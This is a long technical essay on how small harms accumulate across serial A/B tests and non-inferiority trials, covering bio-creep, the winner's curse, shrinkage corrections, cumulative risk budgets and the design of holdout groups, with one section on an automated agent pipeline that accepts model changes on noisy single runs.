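How common bio-creep appears depends on how it is defined. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated settings where approving a drug counts as a failure if it keeps less than a set share of the standard's effect, even if it still works. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's detailed example, only 0.6% of series led to approval of an ineffective drug, but about 5% of approved drugs had lost more than half of the original drug's benefit.

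Surveys of real trials are fairly reassuring about the average new treatment. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained results for 63 of the 83 eligible trials they found in a public register. To their surprise, the new treatments were slightly better than the old ones on average. They still warned that a worse treatment could pass an individual trial. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials and calculated that if 69% of new treatments were worse than the old ones, a treatment that passed a typical trial would have a 56% chance of being worse. The margins filtered out few of the worse treatments, so patients' safety depended mostly on the quality of what researchers chose to test. Two surveys they cite put the average true effect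 near zero, which suggests that 69% is too pessimistic for medicine as a whole.

### What carries over to software

The reassuring result in the simulations depended on estimating each new drug's advantage over placebo. Each analysis calculated this estimate by adding up the steps in the chain, and it accounted for the uncertainty that each step added. The standard treatment changed only if the estimate improved. Routine A/B testing includes no such estimate and does not require an improvement.

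Software also resembles one of the simulations' worse settings. In most of them, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard, so a run of weak drugs did not make the next candidate weaker. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried centring the quality of new drugs slightly below that of the current standard. In one setting with a declining effect, ineffective approvals rose from none to 23% of series, even with the correct analysis. The quality of new software always depends on the current version, because each new version is the current one plus a change.

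Old safeguards can also lose their effect over time, as the older drugs did. For example, users may start to approve permission prompts out of habit. A software series also has hundreds of steps, while the simulations had ten.

People who do not follow their assigned treatment make the problem worse. In *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) report that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment rises from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Users who ignore a new feature during an A/B test have a similar effect, and if more people use the feature after launch, the harm grows beyond what the test measured.

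Software companies have one large advantage over drug makers. It is usually ethical to leave some users on last year's version of a note-taking app, as long as they still get security fixes, while giving patients a placebo may not be.

### Fixed references, running accounts and re-tests

**A fixed reference.** *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 paper on drugs that prevent migraine, argues that trials should tie their margins at least partly to the original placebo data, because the latest head-to-head comparison can hide a gradual loss. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (2020) addresses a related problem in finding out how short a course of treatment can be: if researchers test ever shorter courses and update the control each time, the benefit can erode. The design avoids this by testing all the lengths in one trial. A software company can similarly give different groups the old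 version and several candidate versions at the same time.

The company should also define its budget relative to the fixed version. If it allows a 20% increase each quarter and compares only with the start of that quarter, lost notes can double in a year.

**A running account.** US nuclear regulators limit both the step and the total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide whether the owner of a power plant may change something the licence covers, such as how often staff test a valve. Its guide, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as RG 1.174, bases the limits on how often the reactor core could be expected to suffer damage:

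| Increase from the change, per reactor per year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a figure for total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early. The NRC treats the limits as approximate and reviews a request more closely the closer it comes to a limit.

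The limits alone would let risk build up over many changes. A hundred changes just under 1 in 1,000,000 would add almost the full ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore expects owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes, including any that reduce risk. An owner whose request comes close to the limits has to report the combined impact of its earlier changes and the trend in total risk. Owners may bundle several changes in one request, but they may not offset a higher risk from likely events with a lower risk from unlikely ones. Alcain and colleagues offer software teams a comparable option, which is to base the launch decision only on the worst harm metric.

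The NRC's figures come from an engineering model of the current plant, because core damage is too rare to count. Few software companies have such a model. The note-taking team could instead subtract each launch's expected loss from a fixed budget. Under the loss rule, the 49 launches would use up a 20% budget near the end of the series, even though lost notes had actually fallen by then. Overestimating the harm in this way does little damage if using up the budget leads to a new measurement of the product rather than a ban on launches. Some AI developers have a similar rule that requires a new assessment once enough changes to a model have accumulated.

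**Periodic re-testing.** Each re-test compares the current version with the fixed one, and its result replaces the balance in the account. The re-test should not use the interval rule, because almost any product would again pass a small re-test. The team should launch further changes only if the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than 20%. With 500,000 users per group, the estimated rise must be below about 6%. A product with no accumulated harm passes 82% of the time, compared with 28% for one that is 10% worse and 2.5% for one that has used the full 20%. A budget of 5% would need about 13 times as many users. The re-test covers only harms that show up while it runs, and it does not identify the launches responsible.

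### When software agents accept the changes

All of these rules assume that people decide when a change becomes part of the reference version. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company NetEase that removes people from that step during development. AI agents propose changes to the models that recommend posts and videos in a gaming app, then write the code, train the new model and score it on stored data. Ordinary software with fixed rules adds the change to the working version if the score rises by at least a set amount and no protected metric falls too far. The agents then compare their next idea with the updated version.

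Zhang and colleagues found 1,586 completed evaluations in several months of logs. The system kept 3.8% of the changes it evaluated for one feed and 5.0% for the other, or about 70 in all. A single run was enough to accept a change. The software had an option to raise the threshold for accepting a change to allow for random differences between runs, but it was switched off.

The researchers call the resulting risk the KEEP ratchet. When a change is kept because of a lucky score, it becomes part of the version that all later ideas build on. Because the system accepts only apparent improvements, its record shows steady progress whether or not the model is getting better. If every change were useless and 4% or 5% passed by luck, the system would have kept about as many as it did. The logs cannot show how much of the progress was real. Some of it probably was, since nine reviews of changes that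 had gone through live tests recorded gains with real users.

Like any margin measured against a moving baseline, the check on protected metrics does not limit the total harm, so 30 accepted changes can lower a metric by 30 times the limit. The check also uses the measured value with no allowance for error, so a change that does more harm than the limit allows can pass by chance.

Automation mainly increases the number of trials. The AI models cost NetEase only 3 to 4 yuan per attempt, not counting the computing power for training. At that price a company can run thousands of trials, and a small error rate per trial produces many false acceptances. Nobody checks whether each gain is plausible.

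At NetEase, engineers still choose which candidates go to live tests, and full release depends on a human review. Zhang and colleagues therefore see wasted effort and misleading progress as the immediate dangers, and harm to users as a more distant one. They recommend that the system repeat an evaluation before it changes the working version, and make no change when it has no measure of the noise. Promising candidates could be stored in the meantime. They have not tested these safeguards. Their long-term aim is to automate the live tests and the release too, in which case an accepted error would reach users and become part of the baseline in the same step.

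## Adding up launch estimates

Re-testing against a fixed version takes time and users, so many companies estimate their overall progress by adding up the effects they measured in earlier tests of everything they launched. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (2024), notes that companies also use these totals to divide resources among product groups.

If the note-taking team added up its estimates of the change in lost notes from all 193 launches, the total would be −0.10 on the log scale on average, which would suggest that lost notes fell by about 9%. They actually rose 2.4-fold. The team ran every test correctly, but it used each estimate both to decide whether to launch a change and to measure the change's effect.

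### The bias in one selected result

A change can look good in a test because it is good, because of luck, or both. Companies launch the changes that look good, so the estimates for launched changes tend to be too high, a bias called the winner's curse. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied how it distorts totals in online experiments, and Kessler builds on their reasoning to derive the bias for a single launch.

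Suppose a change truly moves the target metric by Δ, and the test's standard error is τ. The estimate is then Δ + τ*Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The team launches the change if the estimate is above a threshold *k*, which happens when *Z* is above *c* = (*k* − Δ)/τ. The average *Z* among launched changes is the integral of *z*φ(*z*) from *c* upwards, divided by the chance of a launch, 1 − Φ(*c*). The integral equals φ(*c*), by the same step that gave the expected-loss formula. On average, then, the estimate for a launched change is too high by

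bias = τ φ(*c*) / (1 − Φ(*c*)).

Suppose the note-taking team also measures how many notes people write, with a standard error of 0.5%. It launches a feature only if the estimated gain is significant, meaning above 0.98%.

| True gain | Chance of launch | Average estimate if launched |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 1.17% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 1.25% |
| 1.0% | 52% | 1.39% |
| 1.4% | 80% | 1.58% |

When a useless change is launched, its estimated gain is almost as large as that of a change that truly adds 1%. The exaggeration is worst when power is low. At 80% power, the average launched estimate is about an eighth too high, and at 17% power it is two and a half times the true effect.

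This bias has the same sign for every launch, so when the estimates are added up, it grows in proportion to the number of launches, while random errors partly cancel. Running more tests does not help unless each test is also bigger. Chou and colleagues point out that more experiments only give "more precise estimates of the wrong estimand", meaning the wrong quantity. The usual confidence interval around the total is also too narrow. Kessler shows that when every launched test had less than 50% power, the interval contains the true total less often than it should.

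The bias also arises without a threshold. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method for improving an AI system's prompts in repeated cycles, each of which tests several candidates and promotes the one with the largest measured gain. Chaining the measured gains of successive cycles gives an improvement of 29.4%, which the paper treats as too optimistic and recalculates. If five candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the largest measured gain would exceed the true gain by 1.16 standard errors on average.

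### What large replications found

The most direct evidence of the winner's curse comes from repeating a test with many more users. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports three replications of a published test in which rounding the corners of web buttons appeared to raise clicks by 55%. The original test had 919 visits. The replications, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each, found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. Before any results were available, 87 practitioners who had each worked on more than ten tests predicted a median increase of 0.1%.

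With so few visits, only a lift of about 50% or more would have reached significance, and the original result was close to that minimum. If the true lift was below 1%, the test result would have been either non-significant or a huge overestimate.

In 2026, Kohavi and colleagues published eight large tests of website design that were also replications. They covered four popular changes: rounded buttons, faster pages, the field for coupon codes, and a "buy" button that stays on screen. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

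These replications tested claims that had spread because they were striking, and many of the original tests were probably small. A large company's internal tests are much more precise, so they should exaggerate effects less. The replications show that the winner's curse can be severe, but they do not provide a correction factor for a company's own launches.

### The same bias in a harm metric

For a harm metric, a low estimate is the lucky one. A change passes if its estimate is below the threshold, so the bias formula changes sign and has the chance of passing, Φ(*c*), in the denominator:

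bias = −τ φ(*c*) / Φ(*c*).

A change that truly raises lost notes by 10% passes the team's test two times out of three, and when it passes, the average estimated rise is about 6%. A change that truly raises them by 20% rarely passes, but when it does, the average estimated rise is about 9%.

Most of the 200 changes have much smaller effects, so the bias per launch is small. The average launch adds 0.0045 to the log rate of lost notes, but the average estimate is −0.0005. This gap of 0.005 is less than a tenth of one test's standard error. Over 193 launches the gap adds up to 0.96, so the measured total is −0.10 when the true total is 0.87.

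The total is also very noisy. If the team repeated the whole series many times, the sum of its estimates would typically vary by about 0.85. More than half of the repeats would appear to reduce lost notes, and only about one in eight would show a rise as large as the real one.

In principle, the team could calculate the bias and add it back. Multiplying the formula by the chance of passing gives τφ(*c*), the expected distortion that each tested change contributes to the total, whether or not it launches. But *c* depends on the true effect, which is unknown. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and Shen correct totals by plugging estimates into the calculation and estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data.

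The simplest version, which plugs in each raw estimate, overcorrects for tests as noisy as the note-taking team's. It adds about 1.5 instead of 0.96, so lost notes appear to have risen fourfold. This happens because the correction is largest for changes near the launch threshold, and random error makes many more estimates than true effects fall there. A better correction has to account for the spread of the true effects.

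### Shrinking one estimate

Shrinkage corrects for chance by pulling a noisy estimate toward the average of many similar estimates. Suppose that in the test of one launched change, 450 users lost notes in the treatment group and 500 did in the control group. The estimated effect is a 10% fall, or −0.105 on the log scale.

The first step is to find how much of the variation between estimates is real. In the running example the true effects have a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004, and the test error has a variance of 0.063², or 0.004. The estimates therefore have a variance of 0.0044, and only one eleventh of it comes from real differences between changes:

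weight = σ² / (σ² + τ²) = 0.0004 / 0.0044 ≈ 0.09.

The second step is to subtract the average change, 0.005, from the estimate, which gives a difference of −0.105 − 0.005 = −0.110.

The third step is to keep only the real share of that distance:

corrected estimate = 0.005 + 0.09 × (−0.110) ≈ −0.005.

The estimated fall in lost notes shrinks from the measured 10% to about 0.5%. The remaining uncertainty, τ × √weight, is 0.019, only slightly less than the 0.02 the team would have assumed without running the test. The test lowered the chance that the change increases lost notes only from 60% to about 40%, even though the result looked like a clear improvement.

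Selection does not bias the corrected estimate if the assumed average and spread of true effects are right. The corrected estimate is the average true effect of all changes that showed the same result. The launch decision depends only on that result, so among changes with the same result it cannot favour those whose effects were overestimated. The corrected estimates of the 193 launches sum to 0.87 on average, which is the true total.

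### Corrected totals at Amazon

Kessler applied this kind of shrinkage to A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023, using one undisclosed measure of engagement. The corrected total was 0.413 of the raw total, so more than half of the apparent gain was probably luck. The 95% interval around the raw total, 0.97 to 1.03 on the same scale, was far above the corrected figure because it allowed for random error but not for selection.

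The correction also changed how the 12 product groups compared. One group kept 58% of its apparent gain and another only 20%. A company that rewards teams by their uncorrected totals would reward some of them mostly for noise.

No independent measurement of Amazon's true total confirms the 0.413. The estimate assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution and, for simplicity, that every test followed the same launch criteria. Kessler also simulated cases where the assumed distribution was wrong. When the true effects had fatter tails than assumed, the corrected total could be too high or too low, but it was still closer to the true total than the raw one was. The raw total was closer only when the true effects were more than twice as spread out as assumed. Neither total includes interactions between changes.

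### Meta's hybrid method

Ordinary shrinkage can greatly understate large effects, which matters especially for harms. Suppose a bug raises lost notes by 50% in the note-taking test. That increase is more than six standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. The calculation above would still shrink it to about 4%, because a normal distribution with a spread of 2% makes a 50% effect practically impossible.

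Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, a method from Mudd and colleagues at Meta, adjusts the weight for each test. It first estimates the usual variance of true effects, σ², from past experiments. It then replaces σ² in the weight with (*m*² + σ²)/4, where *m* is the test's own estimate. This formula assumes that the average true effect is zero. Small estimates shrink a lot, while extreme ones keep most of their size. In the note-taking example, the 50% rise would shrink only to 45%. The drawback is that the method also shrinks moderately lucky results less than ordinary shrinkage does. It would turn the measured 10% fall in lost notes into a fall of about 4%, compared with 0.5% under ordinary shrinkage.

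The researchers tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, testing the same change on new users the second time. They estimated the effect from the first run and used the second as a stand-in for the true effect.

| Estimate from the first run | Mean absolute error against the second run (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Raw | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

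The hybrid method reduced the error by 21%, and ordinary shrinkage reduced it by 12%. The second run also has random error, which adds to all three error figures, so the methods probably differ by more than this in how close they come to the truth. The result is better evidence than a simulation because it does not assume any distribution of effects. But it concerns errors in single estimates, and a method can improve every estimate and still leave a small bias that adds up over hundreds of launches.

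### Choosing on one part of the data and measuring on the rest

Another approach avoids assumptions about the distribution of effects. The winner's curse arises because the same random error influences both the choice and the measurement, so a company can avoid it by using different users for each. Chou and colleagues do this for past tests at Netflix. They randomly divide the users in each test into, for example, ten parts. They apply the launch rule to nine parts, measure the chosen version on the tenth, and repeat until they have used every part once for measurement.

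The researchers used the method to compare launch rules on 123 past tests, judging each rule by its gains on the slower metric that their new proxy metric stands in for. One candidate rule launched the version with the largest significant gain on the new metric. A looser rule also launched a version if its gain was significant only on the old metric. With raw estimates, the looser rule seemed far better than the stricter one. With separate data for choosing and measuring, the two were about equal, and both beat the existing rule. They estimated that the looser rule would have increased the total gain by 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted it.

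The method tends to give a total that is slightly too low, because a rule that sees only nine-tenths of the users makes slightly worse choices than it would with all of them. Giving more users to the choosing part reduces this bias but leaves fewer for measuring, which usually increases the random error. Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* and conclude that the common practice of splitting the data equally is often not the best choice.

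They also found a way to do the split without user data when the launch rule needs only an estimate and its standard error. If a test's estimate is *m* with standard error τ, one can draw a random standard normal number *z*, then use *m* + τ*z* to decide whether to launch and *m* − τ*z* to measure the effect. This is equivalent to an equal split, and the two numbers have unrelated errors, just as estimates from two real halves of the users would. A company can therefore re-examine thousands of old tests from a spreadsheet of their estimates and standard errors.

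For the note-taking team, this would remove nearly all the bias. With equal halves, the measured total would average about 0.91, compared with a true total of 0.87. But its random error would still be about 0.9, even after averaging over many splits, because splitting the data adds no information about lost notes.

### No correction is best throughout

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections for a company that tests several versions and launches the best-looking one. In their simulations no method was best throughout:

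- With large differences between versions, the uncorrected estimate did best, since luck rarely decided the winner.
- With similar versions, the best method was cross-fitting, which also uses separate data for choosing and measuring.
- With moderate differences, methods that resample the data often had the lowest overall error.

The best method also depended on the purpose. A company that only wants to pick the right version should generally use the uncorrected estimates, because they draw on all the data. A company that wants to predict how the chosen version will perform needs a correction. Corrections usually make an estimate less precise, though, so sometimes the company can no longer tell whether the chosen version beats the current product.

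Small product changes are usually closest to the case of similar versions. A 2% rise in lost notes is less than a third of the note-taking team's standard error. However, the study looks at single experiments, and bias matters more in a sum over many launches. Over 200 launches, a bias grows 200-fold but independent random error grows only about 14-fold, so a company adding up its launches should prefer a method with little bias, even if it is somewhat less precise.

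### Retrying until the harm estimate passes

All these corrections assume that the company counts every test. A team breaks this assumption when it keeps retesting a blocked change until a version passes. Alcain and colleagues call the result the "Safe" winner's curse, because the version that passes looks safe partly through luck.

A single retry can undo most of what a harm check achieves. The note-taking team's check stopped seven of 200 changes. Most of them were only slightly harmful and failed the test by chance, so each would pass an unchanged second test about 94% of the time. If the team retried them, nearly all the harm the check had prevented would reach users.

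The estimates that remain on record are misleading too. Suppose a team tests a change and sees a 25% rise in lost notes, then 17% after a small adjustment, then 6% after another. The team holds the change back after the first two tests and launches it after the third, so the launch record contains only a statistically insignificant rise of 6%. If the adjustments made no real difference, the three tests together show a rise of about 16%, four standard errors above zero.

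Alcain and colleagues suggest hybrid shrinkage, which would make the surviving estimate less extreme but cannot make up for missing tests. Mudd and colleagues explain that shrinkage needs no further adjustment for selection when a company tests many different changes and launches those that meet a fixed rule. Shrinkage does need adjustment when the company tests one change several times and keeps only the passing results. In the example, ordinary shrinkage of the last test alone gives a 1% rise, and shrinkage of all three tests together gives nearly 4%.

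A company needs to record every attempt, link the attempts that belong to one change, and use all of them to estimate the change's harm. If a team has substantially reworked the change, the earlier tests count for less. Someone has to judge how much less, preferably someone outside the team that wants to launch.

### Why corrections cannot recover a small drift

Shrinkage gave the right total for lost notes because the calculation used the true average effect, 0.005, which a real team does not know. That average accounts for nearly all of the answer, since each test has a weight of only one eleventh.

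Analysts often shrink estimates toward zero. Mudd and colleagues do this because true effects are usually small, and it works well for judging single changes. In the note-taking example, it reduces the typical error of one estimate from 0.063 to about 0.02. But shrinking toward zero assumes that there is no drift. The corrected total is a 1% fall in lost notes, with a 95% interval from a 41% fall to a 67% rise. The true 2.4-fold rise lies far outside that interval.

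Averaging over all the ideas the company has tested may fail in the same way. If choosing ideas for their benefits tends to select more harmful ones, an average that includes the rejected ideas underestimates the harm from launches. Mudd and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which a company selects launches on two metrics but corrects the estimates for only one. Ordinary shrinkage performed worse as the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics increased, while the hybrid method held up better.

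Random errors in the benefit and harm estimates can also be related. If the treatment group happens to include more people who write a lot, it will have more notes written and probably more notes lost. Launching the features that appear to do best then makes the harm estimates too high, which partly offsets the bias from the harm check. If lost notes make people write less, this effect reverses and hides more harm.

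The best available average comes from the 200 changes that passed on benefit, including those the harm check later stopped. This average is unbiased if the errors in the two metrics are unrelated, but its standard error is 0.0047, against a drift of 0.005. The team would need about 700 such tests before a drift of this size was two standard errors above zero, and drift may not stay constant for that long. When the team uses the average from its 200 tests for shrinkage, this uncertainty gives the corrected total a standard error of about 0.86, as large as the total itself. In a typical case, the 95% interval would run from less than half the original rate of lost notes to 13 times that rate.

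The errors of 200 separate comparisons accumulate along with the harm. A single comparison of the versions before and after the series, with 500,000 users per group, would estimate the total with a standard error of only about 0.05.

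## Setting up a holdout group

A holdout group is a set of randomly chosen users who keep the old version of a product throughout a series of launches, so that the company can measure the launches' combined effect. The note-taking team would pick this group before its first launch and give the new features only to everyone else. It would then compare how many people in each group lose notes. A harm that every test missed would affect only the users with the new features, so it would no longer cancel out in the comparison.

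### Choosing whom to hold out

The company should draw the group from user accounts, because an account stays the same for months. Martini (2023), in *Holdouts*, warns against using cookies or browsing sessions. Cookies expire and people change devices, so someone in the group can return as a new visitor and get the new features. In Statsig's testing software, according to its manual, *Holdouts*, a holdout covers only tests that assign users in the same way, so a company that runs some tests by account and others by device needs two groups.

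Some features work only if other people have them too. If the app adds shared editing, holding out one colleague breaks the feature for the whole team. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022) recommends holding out entire organisations for such features. This makes estimates less precise, because colleagues share documents and networks and tend to lose notes together. With 20 people per organisation and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the standard error by about 40%.

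In a social network, a holdout group also affects everyone else. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work on the link between two people. If a company holds out 10% of its users, everyone else lacks the feature on about 10% of their links, and the measured effect shrinks accordingly. A 1% holdout group hardly affects other users.

### Deciding the size

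The company has to choose the holdout group's size before the first launch. It can instead run a backtest, which removes launched features from a few users later, but Statsig advises against this in most cases because people lose features they already use. Backtests work best for changes that users cannot see.

Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations* recommends working backwards from the final comparison to the number of users it requires. (Spotify uses "holdback" for what is here called a holdout group.) Suppose the note-taking app has 20 million users and the team holds out 1%, or 200,000. In two weeks, about 200 of them lose a note. After the 193 launches, the other 19.8 million users lose notes at a rate of 2.4 per 1,000, which is about 47,000 people. The standard error of the log change is

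√(1/200 + 1/47,000) ≈ 0.071.

The accumulated rise of 0.87 is 12 standard errors above zero, with a 95% interval of a 2.1-fold to a 2.7-fold rise. This comparison is slightly less precise than one of the team's ordinary tests, but the total it measures is almost 200 times the average harm from one launch.

The next table compares other holdout sizes. Its last column gives the number of launches after which the average total, at 0.0045 per launch, is large enough to detect with 80% power.

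| Share of 20 million users | Users in the group who lose a note in two weeks | Standard error | Smallest rise detected with 80% power | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.22 | 87% | 139 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.071 | 22% | 44 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.032 | 9.5% | 20 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.024 | 7% | 15 |

These figures depend on the size of the product. Martini considers a 1% group too small for almost any company without Facebook's scale, and advises companies that cannot hold out a larger share to skip holdouts. If the note-taking app had 1 million users, a 1% group would contain about ten people who lose a note in two weeks. The comparison would have 80% power only to detect a rise of about 2.4-fold, which is the total harm in the example.

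A larger holdout group leaves fewer users for ordinary tests and keeps more people from improvements. Statsig describes how Instagram chose a large group when it began showing ads because it expected small effects. As the ad business grew, the group became far too expensive, and shrinking it took months of risky work.

Statsig's software compares the holdout group with an equally large random sample of other users instead of with all of them. This raises the note-taking team's standard error from 0.071 to 0.084, but it makes the usual formulas more reliable for metrics where a few users account for much of the total. The distortions those users cause are similar in two groups of the same size and largely cancel.

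### Events too rare for a holdout group

A holdout group gives almost no information about very rare events. Suppose a fault exposes the private notes of 1 user in a million every two weeks. The 200,000 users in the group would have an average of 0.2 cases in two weeks, so they will probably have none.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. With 200,000 users, seeing no cases therefore rules out only rates above about 15 per million, at 95% confidence.

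Comparing the holdout group with everyone else does little to detect a fault this rare. If the launches made the fault five times as common, about 100 of the other 19.8 million users would be affected. If the launches were harmless and the same number of people were affected, the holdout group would have about one case on average, and no cases 37% of the time. Finding no cases in the group would be convincing at the 5% level only after about 300 people outside it had been affected. Even holding out half of all users would detect only a rise of about threefold or more. The company has to investigate these cases individually or track a more common warning sign, such as failed permission checks.

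### Keeping the group out of every change

Companies usually put a new feature behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that turns the feature on or off for each user. The software first checks whether a user is in the holdout group. In Optimizely's testing software, users in that group get the "off" version regardless of which other tests would apply to them.

This check works only if every team uses it. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* says that one team forgetting it is enough to contaminate the group, so Spotify's platform enforces the exclusion across hundreds of teams. GrowthBook, another seller of testing software, selects the holdout by default and warns anyone who opts out.

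The holdout group should be excluded from features released without a test as well as those that passed one. Spotify tells teams to withhold changes from the group even when their impact seems small. This is essential for detecting accumulated harm, because the holdout group is used to measure the combined effect of many small changes.

A company can hold users out of all launches or only those in one part of the product. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* explains that a company-wide group gives a complete view but dilutes the effects of changes to only a few pages. Separate groups for each area give clearer results, but each covers only its own area, and none can measure interactions between areas.

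Engineers normally delete the old code after a launch. With a holdout group, they have to keep both versions working until the holdout ends, and few people use the old one. In *Experiments*, an engineer's account of testing at Twitter, Kufluk (2022) admits to twice breaking something within a year because employees had stopped using it. Twitter learned to give new versions to only half its employees, so that the others would notice faults in the old ones.

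Problems in the old version, which the holdout group uses, can hide harm. If a bug raised the group's lost notes from 1.0 to 2.0 per 1,000, the 2.4-fold rise would look like a 19% rise. Machine-learning models cause a similar problem. Martini points out that a recommendation model frozen for months gets worse as its training data age, which makes the new product look better than it is. The company therefore has to keep retraining the old model on current data.

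### Fixes that everyone must get

Some changes have to reach the holdout group too. A company that finds a security hole or a bug that destroys notes cannot leave 200,000 people exposed to keep its comparison clean. According to Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, most organisations exempt changes such as bug fixes, legal requirements and infrastructure work. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that courts make social media companies keep holdout groups, with an exemption for any change that is unethical to withhold.

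A simple rule is to give everyone the safety fixes for old flaws, and to give fixes for flaws in a new feature only to people who have that feature. The comparison then counts the feature and its fix together.

Facebook has deliberately withheld protections to learn what effect they have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's "minimal integrity holdout", in which the ranking system applied fewer quality rules, such as those against clickbait, to a random group of users. Withholding protections is harder to defend than leaving people on a version that was acceptable when the holdout began.

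The holdout comparison misses the effect of any exempt change, because the change reaches both groups. If an exempt fix cuts lost notes by 10% for everyone, the comparison still shows a 2.4-fold rise, although the true rise since the start is about 2.1-fold.

The opposite error, missing harm from changes that are exempt from the holdout, is more worrying. Infrastructure changes are often exempt, and they include the supposedly neutral launches that Alcain and colleagues showed companies approve too easily. The company should record each exemption and its reason and, as Spotify recommends, name the changes it could not hold back whenever it reports the result.

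### Choosing metrics and an end date

The team should choose its harm metrics at the start and include harms that no product team is trying to influence. The company's definitions may be too narrow. Lubin and colleagues cite a report in which Facebook found that 0.08% of content views were of content that broke its bullying and harassment rules, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds surveyed said they had been bullied in the past seven days. The two figures measure different things, but a holdout comparison based only on the company's figure could miss most of what users experience. The researchers therefore want to add surveys and report results separately for the heaviest users and vulnerable groups.

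LinkedIn's results show why an average is not enough. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) reports that the company kept 2% of members out of a set of experiments. Compared with them, other members viewed more jobs and pages, but the combined changes had a negative effect on gender representation. The paper notes that this pattern could have many causes, including existing differences in society.

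Checking more metrics also produces more false alarms. If a team checks 20 unrelated harm metrics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Dividing the 5% by 20 brings that chance below 5%. It also raises the threshold for significance from 2 to about 3 standard errors, which the rise in lost notes would still clearly exceed.

The end date depends on how quickly the company launches. If the 193 launches take a year, a quarter contains about 48 of them, with an average total of 0.22, or three standard errors for a 1% group. A whole year gives the 12 standard errors calculated earlier, but engineers must maintain the old version four times as long. The old version also becomes less like the current product over time, which Spotify says makes the comparison less useful. Statsig recommends three to six months.

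A long holdout can be wasted if it has no clear question to answer. According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing tested changes in stages, companies often run long holdouts and eventually stop them without learning anything. The note-taking team could write down in advance that it will pause launches if the final interval does not rule out a 20% rise in lost notes. With a 1% holdout group, a product with no accumulated harm would pass that check about 73% of the time.

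### What the comparison counts

At the end of the period, the team stops adding changes and counts lost notes in both groups over the same recent weeks. Counting for four weeks instead of two would give more cases and reduce the standard error from 0.071 to about 0.05. The team's choice of which users to compare with the holdout group determines what the total includes.

GrowthBook compares the holdout group with a random sample of all other users. Those users received the launched features, but some also took part in tests that failed. A test that doubles lost notes among 500,000 people for two weeks causes about 500 more people to lose a note, even if the company then abandons the change. A comparison over the final weeks includes any lasting effects of such tests and the effects of tests still running then. It includes earlier losses only if the team also counts lost notes over the whole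 period.

**Launched changes only.** In *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, Goetz-Weiss and Cai describe a design with three groups. One stays on the old version, one receives only the changes that pass their tests, and the rest take part in the tests. Comparing the two smaller groups gives the effect of the launched changes alone. GrowthBook accepts that this is the most accurate measure of what a company shipped, but objects that it ignores failed tests and leaves fewer users for ordinary testing. A company can account for failed tests by also comparing the old-version group with the users who take part in the tests, but it will still have fewer users for testing.

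Spotify and Etsy measure launched changes without a third group by splitting the holdout group at the end of the period and giving one half all the changes at once. Neither half has seen the failed tests, so those tests don't affect the comparison. In the note-taking example, each half contains only 100,000 users, which raises the standard error to 0.12, but the total is still seven standard errors above zero. The larger drawback is that the half receiving the changes has only a few weeks to get used to them, so harms that build up slowly may not appear.

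To set a harm budget, a company needs to measure the combined effect of the changes it launched. To find out how much harm its whole way of working has caused, it should measure the effect of everything it did, including but not limited to those launches. Companies that cannot run either kind of holdout group can apply shrinkage to the results of past tests, but only if they have a good estimate of the drift.

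### Checks before trusting the result

The team can start by counting the people in each group. A 1% group drawn from 20 million users should contain 200,000, give or take about 900. If the records show 197,000, something has gone wrong, perhaps because the old version sometimes fails to report its data. The missing users may be those with the most problems. If the team counts only active users, a gap can also mean that the launches have made people stay or leave.

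The team should also compare the groups in the weeks before the first launch, when they had the same product. Spotify (2020) described automatic checks for unequal group sizes and pre-existing differences in activity.

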